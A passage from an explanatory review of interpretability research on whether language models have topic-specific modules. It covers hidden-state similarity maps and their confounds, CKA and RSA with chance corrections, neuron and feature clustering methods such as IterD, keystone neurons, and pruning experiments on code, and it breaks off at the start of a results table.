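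To correct for this, Ethayarajh measured the average similarity of random words at each layer and subtracted it from every score. After the adjustment, words from the same sentence in GPT-2 were no more alike than random words. But the adjustment leaves the scores as close together as before. In the example above, they would become 0.1, 0 and −0.1. Subtracting the shared vector before computing similarity would instead give 1, 0 and −1.

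Timkey and van Schijndel argue that the cone is mostly the work of a few coordinates rather than a property of the whole space. In XLNet's last layer, one coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged close to 0. They compared several corrections by checking how well the resulting similarities matched human ratings of word pairs. Standardising worked best:

z_i = (x_i − μ_i) / σ_i

where μ_i is the average of coordinate i over many tokens and σ_i is its standard deviation. This improved the match in nearly every layer of all four models. Subtracting only the average did not help in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant coordinates also vary a great deal.

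Standardising makes a coordinate that barely varies count as much as any other, even if its small variations are noise. Matching human ratings of word meaning is also a different goal from finding topics. Reporting a map both with and without the correction therefore seems safest. The averages should come from separate texts, because subtracting the average of the texts being compared creates negative scores by arithmetic alone. For example, three topics whose hidden states were all at right angles would score −0.5 against one another after this subtraction.

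### Output carried over from earlier layers

Each hidden state includes the output of earlier layers, so the hidden states of successive layers look alike even when the layers do unrelated things. If every layer added a vector of the same length at right angles to all the earlier ones, the hidden states after layers 27 and 28 would have a similarity of about 0.98.

A topic block in a late layer may therefore have formed much earlier. Code and prose already differ in their token embeddings. Unless some layer cancels that difference, every later map will show it, even for layers that process code and prose in exactly the same way. The massive activations in LLaMA2-7B show clear persistence of this kind, appearing in layer 2 and staying nearly constant until layer 30.

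Comparing only what a layer adds, h_ℓ − h_(ℓ−1), partly solves this problem. The OPT maps use this method for the attention heads. But what a layer adds still depends on its input, so a layer that copied a fraction of its input would reproduce any block already there.

### Shared words, layout and position

Two hidden states can also be similar because they belong to the same word. Ethayarajh found that hidden states for the same word in different sentences were more alike than those for different words, although less so in higher layers. Three machine-learning papers will all use words such as "training" and "model", so a map that samples those words may show a block that has little to do with the subject as a whole.

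One way to control for vocabulary is to compare the hidden states of a very common word, such as "the", in biology texts and law texts. The word stays the same, but the topic can still affect its hidden state. In Ethayarajh's experiments, words such as "the" and "of" had some of the lowest similarities across contexts, which means that their hidden states depend heavily on the surrounding text. The comparison doesn't fully remove the effect of vocabulary, because attention heads may have copied information from nearby technical terms into the hidden state for "the".

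Layout can also produce blocks. A program often has a line break within its first few tokens, whereas an essay may run for thirty words before its first full stop. Sampling only early tokens from LLaMA2-7B could therefore include the massive activations at the programs' line breaks but miss those at the essays' full stops, which would make the programs appear almost identical to one another.

The results can also depend on whether the software puts a special token at the start of each text. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that massive activations in Mistral-7B appear on this token if it is present and on the first full stop if it is missing. Two research groups could therefore get different maps from the same model and texts if only one of them adds the token.

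A token's position in the text also has a large effect on similarity scores. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the average similarity between tokens was above 0.99 in the first position but about 0.62 elsewhere. Sampling every text at the same positions, as the OPT study did, prevents the position effect from favouring one topic over another. Sampling late in the text also avoids the first token and usually the first full stop.

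### Comparing whole maps

A similarity map compares texts at one layer. Two common methods compare one such map with another, usually from a different layer or model. These methods can help researchers study topics, but they cannot locate specialised neurons.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe it as characterising a brain region or a model by the distances between its responses to a set of stimuli. With cosine distance, the distance between texts i and j at layer A is

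D_A(i, j) = 1 − cos(h_i, h_j)

and the RSA score of layers A and B is the correlation between D_A(i, j) and D_B(i, j) over all pairs of texts. One of the tables can also come from a hypothesis. To test for topics, a researcher could fill it with 0 for pairs on the same topic and 1 for all other pairs. A high correlation would mean that texts on the same topic tend to be closer together.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses dot products instead of distances. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it as a way to compare layers that may differ in width. Let X be a table with one row per text and one column per coordinate of layer A, after subtracting each column's average. Let Y be the same for layer B. Then

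CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. This is the same as computing the dot product between every pair of texts at each layer, treating the two resulting tables as long vectors, and taking their cosine similarity. A score of 1 means that the texts have the same arrangement in both layers, apart from overall size.

Rotating all the hidden states in a layer changes neither score. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this property, partly because the order of neurons is arbitrary and reordering them is a kind of rotation. But rotation can also destroy the specialisation that researchers look for when they search for modules. Suppose code gives (1, 0) and prose gives (0, 1), so each coordinate responds to only one of them. Rotating both by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Each coordinate now responds to both, but the CKA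 between the two versions is still 1.

According to *Contravariance Theory* (2026), CKA discards the mean of the hidden states but keeps all the dot products between them after centring. RSA also discards the length of each centred hidden state and the average of the dot products that remain. The paper proves that duplicating neurons can be enough to push CKA towards zero. For example, if a layer has 100 uncorrelated neurons with equal variance, adding many copies of one of them leaves the layer's information unchanged, but the new layer's CKA with the original falls towards 0.1. A low score therefore doesn't show that two layers represent different things, and a redundant module could produce one.

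### Blocks from a few unusual inputs

Researchers often compute CKA between every pair of layers in a network and plot the result as a grid. In large networks these grids tend to have a big block of similar layers, which is easy to mistake for a module. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) traces these blocks to a small number of inputs.

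Researchers studied ResNets, a family of networks that classify images. In layers within a block, most of the variation between images lay along a single direction. When this happens, CKA mostly measures whether two layers share that direction. Only a few images had large values along it. These images had blue backgrounds in one network and white backgrounds in another with the same design but a different random starting point. When the researchers left out the 10% of images with the largest values, the block vanished in all three networks they tested. In one of them, leaving out 1% was enough.

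Layers in a block with high CKA between neighbours may still do different work. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) found that each layer in such a block still applies a nonlinear transformation to its input.

These results come from image networks, and blocks in transformers may have a different cause. But massive activations could easily have a similar effect. If a sample contained a few first tokens among hundreds of ordinary ones, they would account for most of the dot products in the table. Nguyen and colleagues removed the inputs with the longest hidden states and checked whether the pattern remained, a test simple enough to apply to any model.

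### Scores that arise by chance

Even two unrelated layers usually have a CKA above zero. To measure this baseline, a researcher can shuffle the texts at one layer, so that its hidden state for a news article is paired with the other layer's hidden state for a program. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average score after such a shuffle:

expected CKA = √(P_A × P_B) / (m − 1)

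Here m is the number of texts, and P is the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions the hidden states vary along. P is 1 if the hidden states all lie on one line, and at most m − 1 if they spread out evenly.

This makes CKA nearly useless on small samples. If ten texts spread evenly over nine directions at both layers, the expected score after shuffling is 9/9, or 1, so any two such layers would appear identical. With 1,000 texts that vary along 20 directions, the expected score is only 0.02.

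Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose a general correction. They shuffle the pairing many times, recompute the score each time, and find the threshold τ that only 5% of the scores exceed. The calibrated score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if s is below τ. They also compute a p-value, which is roughly the share of shuffles that score at least as high as the true pairing:

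p = (1 + number of shuffles scoring at least s) / (1 + number of shuffles)

Searching many layers creates a second problem. The highest score among thousands of pairs of layers will be high even if the layers in each pair are unrelated, and it rises with the number of layers. Gröger and colleagues therefore apply each shuffle to all the layers at once and compare the highest score from the unshuffled data with the highest score from each shuffle.

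They used this method to re-examine the Platonic representation hypothesis, the claim that models of images and models of language become more alike as they improve. With 1,024 images and captions and 204 pairs of models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. A different score, which counts how many nearest neighbours an item shares across the two models, kept a correlation of about 0.85. They concluded that the models are alike in which items they place close together but not in the overall arrangement.

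Shi and colleagues dispute this conclusion. The chance level of CKA is highest in the layers whose hidden states vary along the most directions, so calibrating the maximum over layers can subtract too much from larger models. In the first Llama family, calibration changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the model, the trend stayed positive. They also point to a debiased version of CKA, which has an expected score of zero after shuffling.

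Researchers agree that similarity scores need correcting but disagree about how. Choosing the layer before looking at the results is sensible. A shuffle that tests whether two layers have anything in common can't show whether topics matter, because two layers of one model processing the same texts almost certainly have something in common. To test whether topics matter, a researcher has to shuffle the topic labels instead.

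### How many texts a map contains

The 100 hidden states in each OPT map form 4,950 pairs, but they come from only ten texts, and every token in a text has the same topic. For a question about topics, there are therefore only ten independent samples. Taking more tokens from an article improves the estimate of that article's average hidden state, but doesn't show whether another article on the same topic would have a similar average. There may be even fewer than ten independent samples, since two of the texts came from the Linux kernel and probably share its coding conventions.

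The same limit applies to comparisons between models. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) averages CKA over 91 pairs of language models, but the pairs come from only 14 models.

Tokens from the same article tend to be alike, and a label-shuffling test has to account for this. If someone shuffled labels among the 100 hidden states individually, tokens from one article would end up in different groups. The true labels would then beat almost every shuffle even if topic had no effect. Gröger and colleagues note that clustered samples need shuffles that keep each cluster together. Here, that means moving all ten tokens of an article at once.

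With four news articles, three papers and three pieces of code, there are 10! / (4! × 3! × 3!) = 4,200 ways to assign the labels. Exchanging the labels "paper" and "code" doesn't change which texts are grouped together, so only 2,100 groupings are distinct. A computer can try them all. The smallest possible p-value is 1/2,100, or about 0.0005, which is low enough to detect a strong overall pattern.

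Ten texts are too few to test each category separately at each layer. There are only 120 ways to choose three texts out of ten, so the smallest possible p-value for the machine-learning papers alone is about 0.008. The usual correction for testing 32 layers separately multiplies this by 32, giving 0.27, so no pattern in those three papers could have passed the test, however clear it looked on the map. Testing the maximum over all layers would avoid the multiplication, but adding texts helps much more. Twenty texts divided equally between two topics allow 92,378 groupings.

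The shuffle should also cover the entire analysis. *Representational structure or task structure?* (Cai, Schuck and colleagues, 2019) showed that a standard way of preparing brain scans can itself create structure in a similarity matrix. If a researcher chooses coordinates or layers because they separate the true topics well, they have to repeat that choice after every shuffle, or the true labels will have an unfair advantage.

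### A protocol for testing topics

The following procedure would be a reasonable way to test whether a model's hidden states distinguish biology from law for reasons other than style, wording and chance.

1. Collect 40 texts on each subject, half from textbooks and half from online forums, with no author appearing twice. Set aside half of each group for the final test, and use the rest to choose a layer and settle the other details.

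2. Sample the same common words, such as "the" and "of", at similar positions in every text. Leave out the first token, the first full stop and the first line break. Then repeat the analysis on versions of the texts with the technical terms masked.

3. Record both the hidden state and what the chosen layer adds to it, in a number format that can hold very large values. Estimate each coordinate's average and standard deviation from unrelated texts, and use them to standardise the hidden states. Repeat the analysis with the largest coordinates removed instead.

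4. Average the sampled tokens so that each text has one vector. Compare only textbook passages with forum posts, and subtract the average similarity of pairs on different subjects from that of pairs on the same subject. Neither kind of pair shares a style, so style cannot explain a difference between them.

5. Shuffle the subject labels among whole texts, separately for textbooks and forums, and recompute the result 9,999 times. The smallest possible p-value is then 1 in 10,000.

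6. Run everything again on an untrained copy of the model. Texts that share words can have similar hidden states even without training, so the trained model should show a clearly larger difference.

If the difference held up in the texts set aside at the start, it would show that the chosen layer contains information about the subject that carries over to new authors and across two styles. If it also remained after the most obvious technical terms were masked, those terms could not fully explain it. The topic would then be decodable in a stronger sense than the OPT maps could show.

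Even then, the model might not have neurons dedicated to biology. Armstrong and colleagues identified academic subjects from activations in models where no neuron came close to being dedicated to a single subject.

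## Sorting neurons by the topics that activate them

To find specialised groups of neurons, researchers can run many texts through a model, measure how strongly each neuron responds to each text, and group neurons with similar responses. Such a group could respond more strongly to one topic even if each neuron's response barely differed between topics. However, this method will produce groups from almost any data, so researchers need to compare its results with a null baseline.

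### Experts in an ordinary transformer

In *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) looked for groups of specialised neurons in two Google models, the ordinary transformer T5 and the mixture-of-experts model Switch Transformer. In Switch Transformer, some feed-forward layers consist of separate blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only one of them.

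The study tested 576 narrow functions rather than topics. Of these, 529 involved telling apart two senses of a word, 39 involved recognising true facts of a particular kind, and eight were language tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. To score a neuron on a function, the researchers ranked the examples by the neuron's highest activation on each and computed the average precision, which is high if the examples from one class come first. Suppose the ranking of four sentences is river "bank", money "bank", river "bank", money "bank". River sentences make up 1/1 of the list down to the first river sentence and 2/3 down to the second, so the average precision is the mean of these, about 0.83.

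For every function, the researchers picked the top 1% of neurons in each layer. In untrained models, the sets for two functions shared about 1% of their neurons, as expected by chance. In trained models, the sets overlapped much more, especially when the functions were of the same kind. But some neurons were useful for both facts and tasks, so the kinds were not cleanly separated.

Zhang and colleagues then checked whether these neurons gather in particular experts. T5 has no experts, so they created some with MoEfication, an earlier technique for turning an ordinary model into a mixture of experts. It divides the neurons of a trained feed-forward layer into groups based on correlations between them. They used only the grouping, so T5 still ran with all its neurons and its original weights.

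An expert counted as specialised in a kind of function if it contained more of the top neurons for that kind of function than a random draw would give it, at a significance level of 0.001. The table shows the share of T5's experts that met this criterion.

| Model and grouping | Word senses | Facts | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, MoEfication | 33.8% | 21.4% | 12.0% |
| Trained, random groups | 25.2% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
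| Untrained, random groups | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

A quarter of the random groups passed the test for word senses. The test assumes that the top neurons for different functions are independent, but one neuron can be among the best for many pairs of word senses. A random group that contains a few such neurons will pass. Without the random groups in the second row, the 33.8% would have looked like strong evidence for modules. The results for facts and tasks are more convincing, because MoEfication produced several times as many specialised experts as random grouping.

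Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the experts mattered. They divided each of T5's feed-forward layers into 96 experts, ranked these by their scores on four tasks, and added random noise to the activations of the highest-scoring experts in the last four layers. Disturbing 10% of the experts in those layers, about 3% of all the experts in the model, lowered average accuracy by nearly 30%, to chance level. When the disturbed share exceeded 6%, accuracy fell further than it did when they added noise to the same number of individually high-scoring neurons, which suggests that neurons in an expert work together.

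But the noise also harmed performance on five tasks that were not used to choose the experts. The experts were therefore important for language tasks in general, and the experiment did not show that any of them mattered for only one task.

The evidence from Switch Transformer is weaker. Zhang and colleagues restricted the last four layers to specialised experts or to an equal number of unspecialised ones, then trained the model briefly on each of seven tasks. Average accuracy was 74.5% with only specialised experts, 72.8% with only unspecialised ones and 73.2% with no restriction. Without the specialised experts, average accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point, and the model did slightly better on two of the tasks.

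To find out when the groups form, the researchers trained both models from scratch for 200,000 steps and compared each saved version with the next. The ranking of experts by their scores had largely settled after about 15% of training, while the ranking of individual neurons took about 75%. Averaging over many neurons makes an expert's score steadier than a single neuron's, but the experts also settled faster than random groups of neurons, whose scores are averaged too. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training first builds a coarse modular structure and then refines what each neuron does.

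### Neurons that stay active throughout a text

Grouping neurons by text works partly because the same neurons tend to stand out from one token of a text to the next, which *Prompt-prompted Adaptive Structured Pruning for Efficient LLM Generation* (2024) calls flocking. The researchers scaled each token's activations to length one, so that only their relative sizes mattered, and plotted them with one row per token and one column per neuron. The plots had vertical streaks in nearly every feed-forward layer. The streaks generally differed between texts, and the researchers used this to reduce the computation needed to run models. Their method records which neurons are strongest while a model reads a prompt, then uses only those neurons to write the answer.

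Flocking does not by itself show that a model has topic modules, even though each text appears to use its own set of neurons. Flocking also occurred with randomised inputs, which have no topic. And, as with similarity maps, differences between texts need not be differences between topics.

The set of active neurons may also change within a long answer. *Batch-wise Adaptive Pruning* (2026) found that important neurons in a reasoning model periodically stopped firing and started again as the model worked on mathematics and science questions. A neuron's average activation over a whole text may therefore combine several stages of work.

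### Partitioning neurons and texts together

Zhang and colleagues chose in advance which functions to look for. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models* that nobody knows beforehand which functions a model keeps separate, so a method should find the groups of neurons and the groups of texts at the same time.

The researchers took 8,400 prompts from a public collection, 1,200 in each of seven categories: coding, mathematics, linguistics, general knowledge, translation, ethics and writing. They kept only prompts that clearly belonged to one category, which probably makes the categories easier to separate than in ordinary use. They used 7,000 prompts to find the modules and set aside 1,400 for testing. They studied three versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

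The method starts from a table with one row per neuron and one column per text. Each entry is the neuron's average absolute activation over the text's tokens. Yu and colleagues then standardise each row, so an entry A(i, j) of 2 means neuron i was two standard deviations more active on text j than its average across the texts.

The method divides the neurons into K groups and the texts into K groups, then pairs each group of neurons with a group of texts to form a module. Module k consists of the neurons U_k and the texts S_k. Every neuron and every text must belong to exactly one module, and no module can be empty. Yu and colleagues describe this as a simplification that captures each neuron's primary function.

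A good partition should have high activations inside its modules. The activation score is

ξ = (sum of A(i, j) over all neuron–text pairs in the same module) / (number of such pairs)

This score alone can favour one huge module and many tiny ones, so the method multiplies it by a balance score:

B = K / Σ_k [1 / (|U_k| × |S_k|)]

where |U_k| and |S_k| are the numbers of neurons and texts in module k. B is the harmonic mean of the module sizes, counted in neuron–text pairs, and a single tiny module pulls it down sharply. The method tries to maximise L = ξ × B.

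Trying every partition would be impossible, so an algorithm called IterD starts from a rough grouping made by a standard clustering method and improves it step by step. It holds the texts fixed and moves each neuron in turn to the module that gives the highest L. It then holds the neurons fixed and does the same for the texts. It repeats both steps until nothing moves. The result may depend on the starting point, because IterD stops when no single move raises L, even if moving several neurons together would.

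A table with four neurons and four texts is small enough to work through by hand:

| | Program 1 | Program 2 | Essay 1 | Essay 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Neuron 2 | 1.4 | 0 | −1.4 | 0 |
| Neuron 3 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neuron 4 | 0 | −1.4 | 0 | 1.4 |

Suppose IterD starts with neurons 1 and 3 grouped with the programs, and neurons 2 and 4 with the essays. The eight entries inside the modules add up to 0, so L is 0. Moving neuron 1 to the essays would lower L to −1.5, so neuron 1 stays. Moving neuron 2 to the programs raises the sum to 2.8 and ξ to 0.35. The modules now contain six pairs and two pairs, so B is 3 and L is 1.05. Moving neuron 3 to the essays raises the sum to 6.8 and ξ to 0.85. Both modules now contain four pairs, so B is 4 and L is 3.4. Neuron 4 stays, and moving any of the texts would lower L, so the algorithm stops with one module for programs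 and one for essays.

### The modules in Qwen2.5

Yu and colleagues compared IterD with five standard clustering methods. The table gives the results for the largest model with ten modules. The last column shows how often a simple classifier correctly identified the category of a new text using only the average activation of each module.

| Method | ξ | B (millions) | L (millions) | Classifier accuracy |
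|---|---|---|---|---|
| IterD | 0.702 | 35.9 | 25.2 | 75.4% |
| Spectral co-clustering | 0.522 | 32.3 | 16.9 | 64.9% |
| K-means | 0.639 | 20.6 | 13.1 | 70.7% |
| Mini-batch K-means | 0.624 | 20.1 | 12.5 | 73.4% |
| Agglomerative clustering | 0.518 | 18.8 | 9.8 | 73.0% |
| Spectral clustering | 0.384 | 3.4 | 1.3 | 61.4% |

IterD's high L is expected, because it maximises L and the other methods were designed to maximise something else. Classifier accuracy is a fairer comparison, since it is measured on texts that were not used to form the modules. IterD leads the next best method by only two percentage points in accuracy. L also seems to be a poor guide to accuracy, as the method with the second-highest L has the second-lowest accuracy.

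The researchers named each module by giving another language model the texts that activated it most and asking what those texts had in common. With ten modules in the 3-billion-parameter model, one was labelled "Algorithmic Programming". With 20, programming was split into narrower modules, including one for analysing and debugging code and one for software and systems. Modules for creative, formal and professional writing also replaced a general writing module. The programming module had more neurons in layer 23 than in any other layer, while the number of neurons in the mathematics and physics module peaked in layers 15 and 32.

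These labels are suggestive, but the language model was asked for them on the assumption that each set of texts had something in common. Some labels also have little to do with topics. When Yu and colleagues asked for only five modules, the descriptions were prompts that specify a task or persona, short direct queries, non-English text, creative writing, and algorithmic programming problems. The short queries could be grouped together only because of their length. The first few tokens of any prompt make up a larger share of a short text, so neurons that respond strongly to those tokens will have a higher average activation on short texts. This might also explain why the modules for direct queries and information retrieval are concentrated in layers 1 and 2, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the simplicity of the tasks.

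### What the partition would return without modules

The method has to return K modules whatever data it receives. Shuffling the entries within each row of the small table, separately for every neuron, removes any real connection between neurons and kinds of text. One such shuffle gives:

| | Program 1 | Program 2 | Essay 1 | Essay 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Neuron 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 | −1.4 |
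| Neuron 3 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Neuron 4 | 1.4 | −1.4 | 0 | 0 |

The best partition now groups neurons 1 and 4 with Program 1 and Essay 2, and neurons 2 and 3 with Program 2 and Essay 1. These groups are meaningless, yet L is 2.4, about 70% of its value before the shuffle.

Chance matters much less in a large table. For ten equal modules in a shuffled table of N neurons and M texts, a standard result about random matrices limits ξ to roughly

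10 × (1/√N + 1/√M)

provided that a few extreme values do not dominate the table. The largest Qwen2.5 model in the study has about 530,000 neurons, so with 7,000 texts the limit is about 0.13. The reported ξ of 0.70 is far above this. Yu and colleagues report no test on shuffled activations, but their modules would almost certainly have passed this one.

Passing the test would show only that neurons' responses are correlated, which can happen without modules. Imagine a model in which half the neurons become steadily more active as texts get longer and the other half become steadily less active. If text lengths followed a bell curve, a partition into equal modules would have a ξ of about 0.80, higher than the real model's score. But the method would have created those modules by dividing a smooth scale that has no boundaries in it.

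Yu and colleagues present a heat map in which each set of neurons is most active on its own set of texts. This pattern would rule out the length example, where all the neurons that prefer long texts would respond to every group of long texts, but it could still come from a mixture of many smooth properties. The pattern is also partly guaranteed, since the algorithm chose the sets to make activations within modules high. A stricter test would generate artificial activations with the same correlations as the real ones but no distinct clusters, and check whether the real model scores higher.

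The balance score, B, also favours modules of equal size. In the largest model, B would be about 37.1 million if all ten modules were exactly equal, and IterD reached 35.9 million. The modules are therefore nearly the same size, but because the objective rewards this, their sizes do not show whether the model devotes equal numbers of neurons to programming and to writing. The method also does not determine how many modules exist. In the same model, ξ rose from 0.45 with five modules to 1.01 with 20, as one would expect when smaller groups can fit the data more closely.

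The classifier result also lacks a baseline. Guessing among seven categories would be right 14% of the time, but a classifier using the average activations of ten random groups of neurons might do better, and Yu and colleagues do not report that comparison. Even if the modules did much better than random groups, that would only show that the category is easy to decode from their activations.

Most importantly, Yu and colleagues did not run an ablation, which would mean removing the programming module to see whether the model could still program and whether it could still do everything else. They call the modules "decoupled", but their evidence only shows when neurons are active, not whether one module can work without the others.

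### Groups by response and groups by effect

Lange and colleagues found that, in digit-recognition networks, sorting neurons by what activates them gave different groups from sorting them by their effect on the output. Yu and colleagues sort neurons only by what activates them, so their modules could look quite different if they sorted by effect.

Lange and colleagues measured response by whether two neurons' activations rose and fell together across images, and by whether the same small changes to an image affected both. They measured effect by whether small changes in the two neurons moved the final layer in similar directions, and by whether changing one neuron altered how much the other mattered for the network's error. Using each of the four measures with and without rescaling gave the eight groupings. Training increased the agreement among the response-based groupings, but much of the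 agreement among the effect-based ones already existed in untrained networks.

They scored each grouping with a measure from network science, usually written Q:

Q = (share of all similarity that lies within groups) − (share expected by chance)

Unlike L, Q corrects for chance, but it can still be high for reasons unrelated to specialised functions. Lange and colleagues found that dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off neurons, raised Q more than any other technique they tried, although they had expected it to lower Q by spreading each function over more neurons. Q rose because dropout made neurons in the same group behave almost like copies of one another. A tight cluster may therefore contain copies of a single signal rather than neurons that cooperate on a task.

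### Clusters of sparse-autoencoder features

Sorting neurons into exclusive groups is awkward if many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Some researchers instead group the features found by a sparse autoencoder.

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, studied about 16,000 features from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They ran 50,000 documents through the model in blocks of 256 tokens and recorded which features were active in each block. To measure how often two features occurred together, they compared several formulas, including the phi coefficient:

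φ = (m₁₁ m₀₀ − m₁₀ m₀₁) / √[(m₁₁ + m₁₀)(m₀₁ + m₀₀)(m₁₁ + m₀₁)(m₁₀ + m₀₀)]

Here m₁₁ is the number of blocks in which both features are active, m₀₀ the number in which neither is, and m₁₀ and m₀₁ the numbers in which only one is. If two features are each active in 100 of 1,000 blocks, both should be active in about ten blocks by chance, which gives φ = 0. If both are active in 50, φ is 0.44.

Li and colleagues divided the features into two clusters, which they called "lobes" by analogy with the brain. One was most active on mathematics and code, and the other on ordinary English. Dividing the features into three clusters mostly split the English lobe into one for short messages and dialogue and another for scientific papers. Every formula they tried produced the mathematics-and-code lobe.

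They then tested whether features that occur together also point in similar directions in activation space. They clustered the features again by direction alone and compared the two sets of clusters. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above the agreement after shuffling the cluster labels. A classifier also predicted a feature's lobe from its direction, with an accuracy 74 standard deviations above that for random directions. Chance is an implausible explanation for these results, but with 16,000 features even a modest relationship can be many standard deviations from chance. The figures therefore measure how certain the relationship is rather than how strong it is.

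The lobe is also a set of directions in the hidden state after one layer. Li and colleagues did not trace those directions to particular neurons or attention heads, and they did not ablate the lobe. Shared symbols and layout could be enough to make mathematics and code features occur together.

*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Composable Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, a smaller study from 2025, did intervene on the features it grouped. It used a handful of prompts about facts such as the capital of a country, grouped features that were active together, and found separate components for countries and for relations. Ablating a component changed the model's answers in predictable ways, and amplifying one made the model answer as if the question had been different. The researchers could also combine the two kinds. For example, if they amplified the "China" and "currency" components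 during a question about the capital of France, one would expect an answer like "yuan".

Most country components appeared from the first layer onwards, while relation components were concentrated in later layers. The researchers changed the components and observed the effect, which is better evidence of function than the lobes provide. But a country is much narrower than a domain such as geography, and controlling the model's answers about countries does not show that its other abilities are unaffected.

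### Neurons active on every task

All these methods look for parts that respond to some texts more than others. In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead searched for parts that are highly active whatever the model is doing. They use "neuron" more broadly than usual, to mean any row or column of a weight matrix, including those in attention heads.

They gave each model four prompts, covering general knowledge, mathematics, code and multilingual questions, and kept the neurons that were among the most active on all four. They then set the highest-ranked ones to zero, a few more at a time, until the model's abilities collapsed, and called the resulting set "keystone neurons". Llama 3.1 8B had only 30 among its 1,245,184 neurons, and in most models they made up less than 0.2%. When they repeated the search with five separate groups of prompts, the average overlap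 between the sets ranged from 74% to 97%, depending on the model.

Removing the 90 keystone neurons from the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B cut its score to zero on all four benchmarks, while removing 90 random neurons barely affected it. Guessing on a multiple-choice exam would score above zero, so the model had evidently stopped producing usable answers. Removing Qwen3-8B's keystone neurons also cut its benchmark scores to zero, but the model could still predict text. Its perplexity on ordinary web pages, a measure of how badly it predicts them, rose only from 15.7 to 19.5. Removing random neurons from Qwen3-8B raised perplexity to 17.2 and cut its mathematics score from 94% to 64%, so the contrast between keystone and random neurons is less sharp in this model.

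Keystone neurons seem to differ from the massive activations described earlier, which could be replaced by their averages without harm. When Ji and colleagues replaced the activations of Llama's keystone neurons with their average over a response, benchmark scores still fell to zero. The comparison is imperfect, because massive activations occur on a few specific tokens, while the averages for keystone neurons covered every token of the response.

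The researchers also trained only the keystone neurons of this model on mathematics problems. Its score on one mathematics test rose from 49.6% to 51.2%, while its scores on general knowledge, multilingual questions and code changed by less than two percentage points. Every subject depends on these neurons, yet training them on one had little effect on the others, possibly because the weights changed very little. An improvement in one skill after retraining a set of neurons is therefore weak evidence that the set is specific to that skill.

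Keystone neurons are a particular problem for methods that assign every neuron to one module. Yu and colleagues standardise each neuron's activations, which removes a keystone neuron's high average and leaves only its fluctuations. A neuron that every task needs could then be assigned to the programming module because it is slightly more active on code. Ablating that module would stop the model from programming, but also from doing almost everything else.

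## Switching off the neurons of one topic

A model may not need the neurons that respond to programming in order to handle programming, so researchers test this by switching them off, which is called ablation. The results depend heavily on which domains they compare. Removing 2% of a model's neurons can destroy its ability to predict Chinese text while hardly affecting its English, but academic subjects are harder to separate.

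### Removing code from general text

Selective pruning, an early version of this experiment, was meant to delete a skill from a model. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, used it to make models forget computer code while keeping their ability to predict other text. They gave each neuron a score:

score(n) = importance of n on the data to forget / (importance of n on the data to keep + ε)

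Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and importance is usually the neuron's average absolute activation. A neuron that averages 0.6 on code and 0.1 on other text scores about 6. The researchers deleted the 2% of feed-forward neurons with the highest scores, recalculated the scores in the damaged model, and repeated this 50 times until no neurons were left. The other text, on which the model was meant to keep its ability, came from the Pile, a large general collection, without the part from the code-sharing site GitHub.

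Early experiments in 2023 measured "separability", the extent to which different parts of a model are responsible for different tasks. To measure it, one plots accuracy on code against accuracy on general text after each round of pruning. Separability is 0% if the model loses both at the same rate, and 100% if it loses all its accuracy on code before losing any on general text. Larger models scored roughly 65 to 75% for code against general text, but only 20 to 35% for Python against code as a whole. The score covers the whole pruning process, so much of it can come from stages when the model is already too damaged to use.

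In the largest OPT model Pochinkov and Schoots tested, with 6.7 billion parameters, switching off enough neurons to reduce accuracy on code by 35% also reduced accuracy on the Pile by 5%. When accuracy on code fell by 80%, accuracy on the Pile fell by 20%. Some neurons are therefore much more important for code than for other text, but removing most of the model's coding ability this way noticeably harms its other abilities.

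They also pruned attention neurons, which are single coordinates of a head's output before the model adds it to the residual stream. In OPT-1.3B, the largest gap between accuracy lost on code and accuracy lost on the Pile was 59.6 points when they pruned feed-forward neurons and 28.4 when they pruned attention neurons. Pruning whole attention heads worked worse than either. One explanation is that heads do general work that both code and prose require, such as fetching earlier words.

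The contrast disappeared in Pythia-1.4B, where the gaps were 46.2 and 46.6 points. Pythia was the only language model in the comparison trained without dropout. Pochinkov and Schoots suggest that dropout makes feed-forward neurons more specialised, although they had expected the opposite. Lange and colleagues were similarly surprised when dropout raised the modularity score of their digit-recognition networks. But Pythia also differs from the other models in its training data, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of dropout.

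### Biology, chemistry and physics in Mistral 7B

In a follow-up, *Modularity in Transformers*, Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024) applied the method to narrower domains in Mistral 7B and a vision transformer, which uses a similar design to classify images. For each of 19 collections of text, they removed the highest-scoring neurons from Mistral until its next-token accuracy on that collection had fallen by about a fifth. This meant removing 3.4% of the neurons on average. They then tested each damaged model on the other collections. The table shows part of the results, with accuracy as a percentage of its original level.

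| Neurons removed | Biology | Chemistry | Physics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
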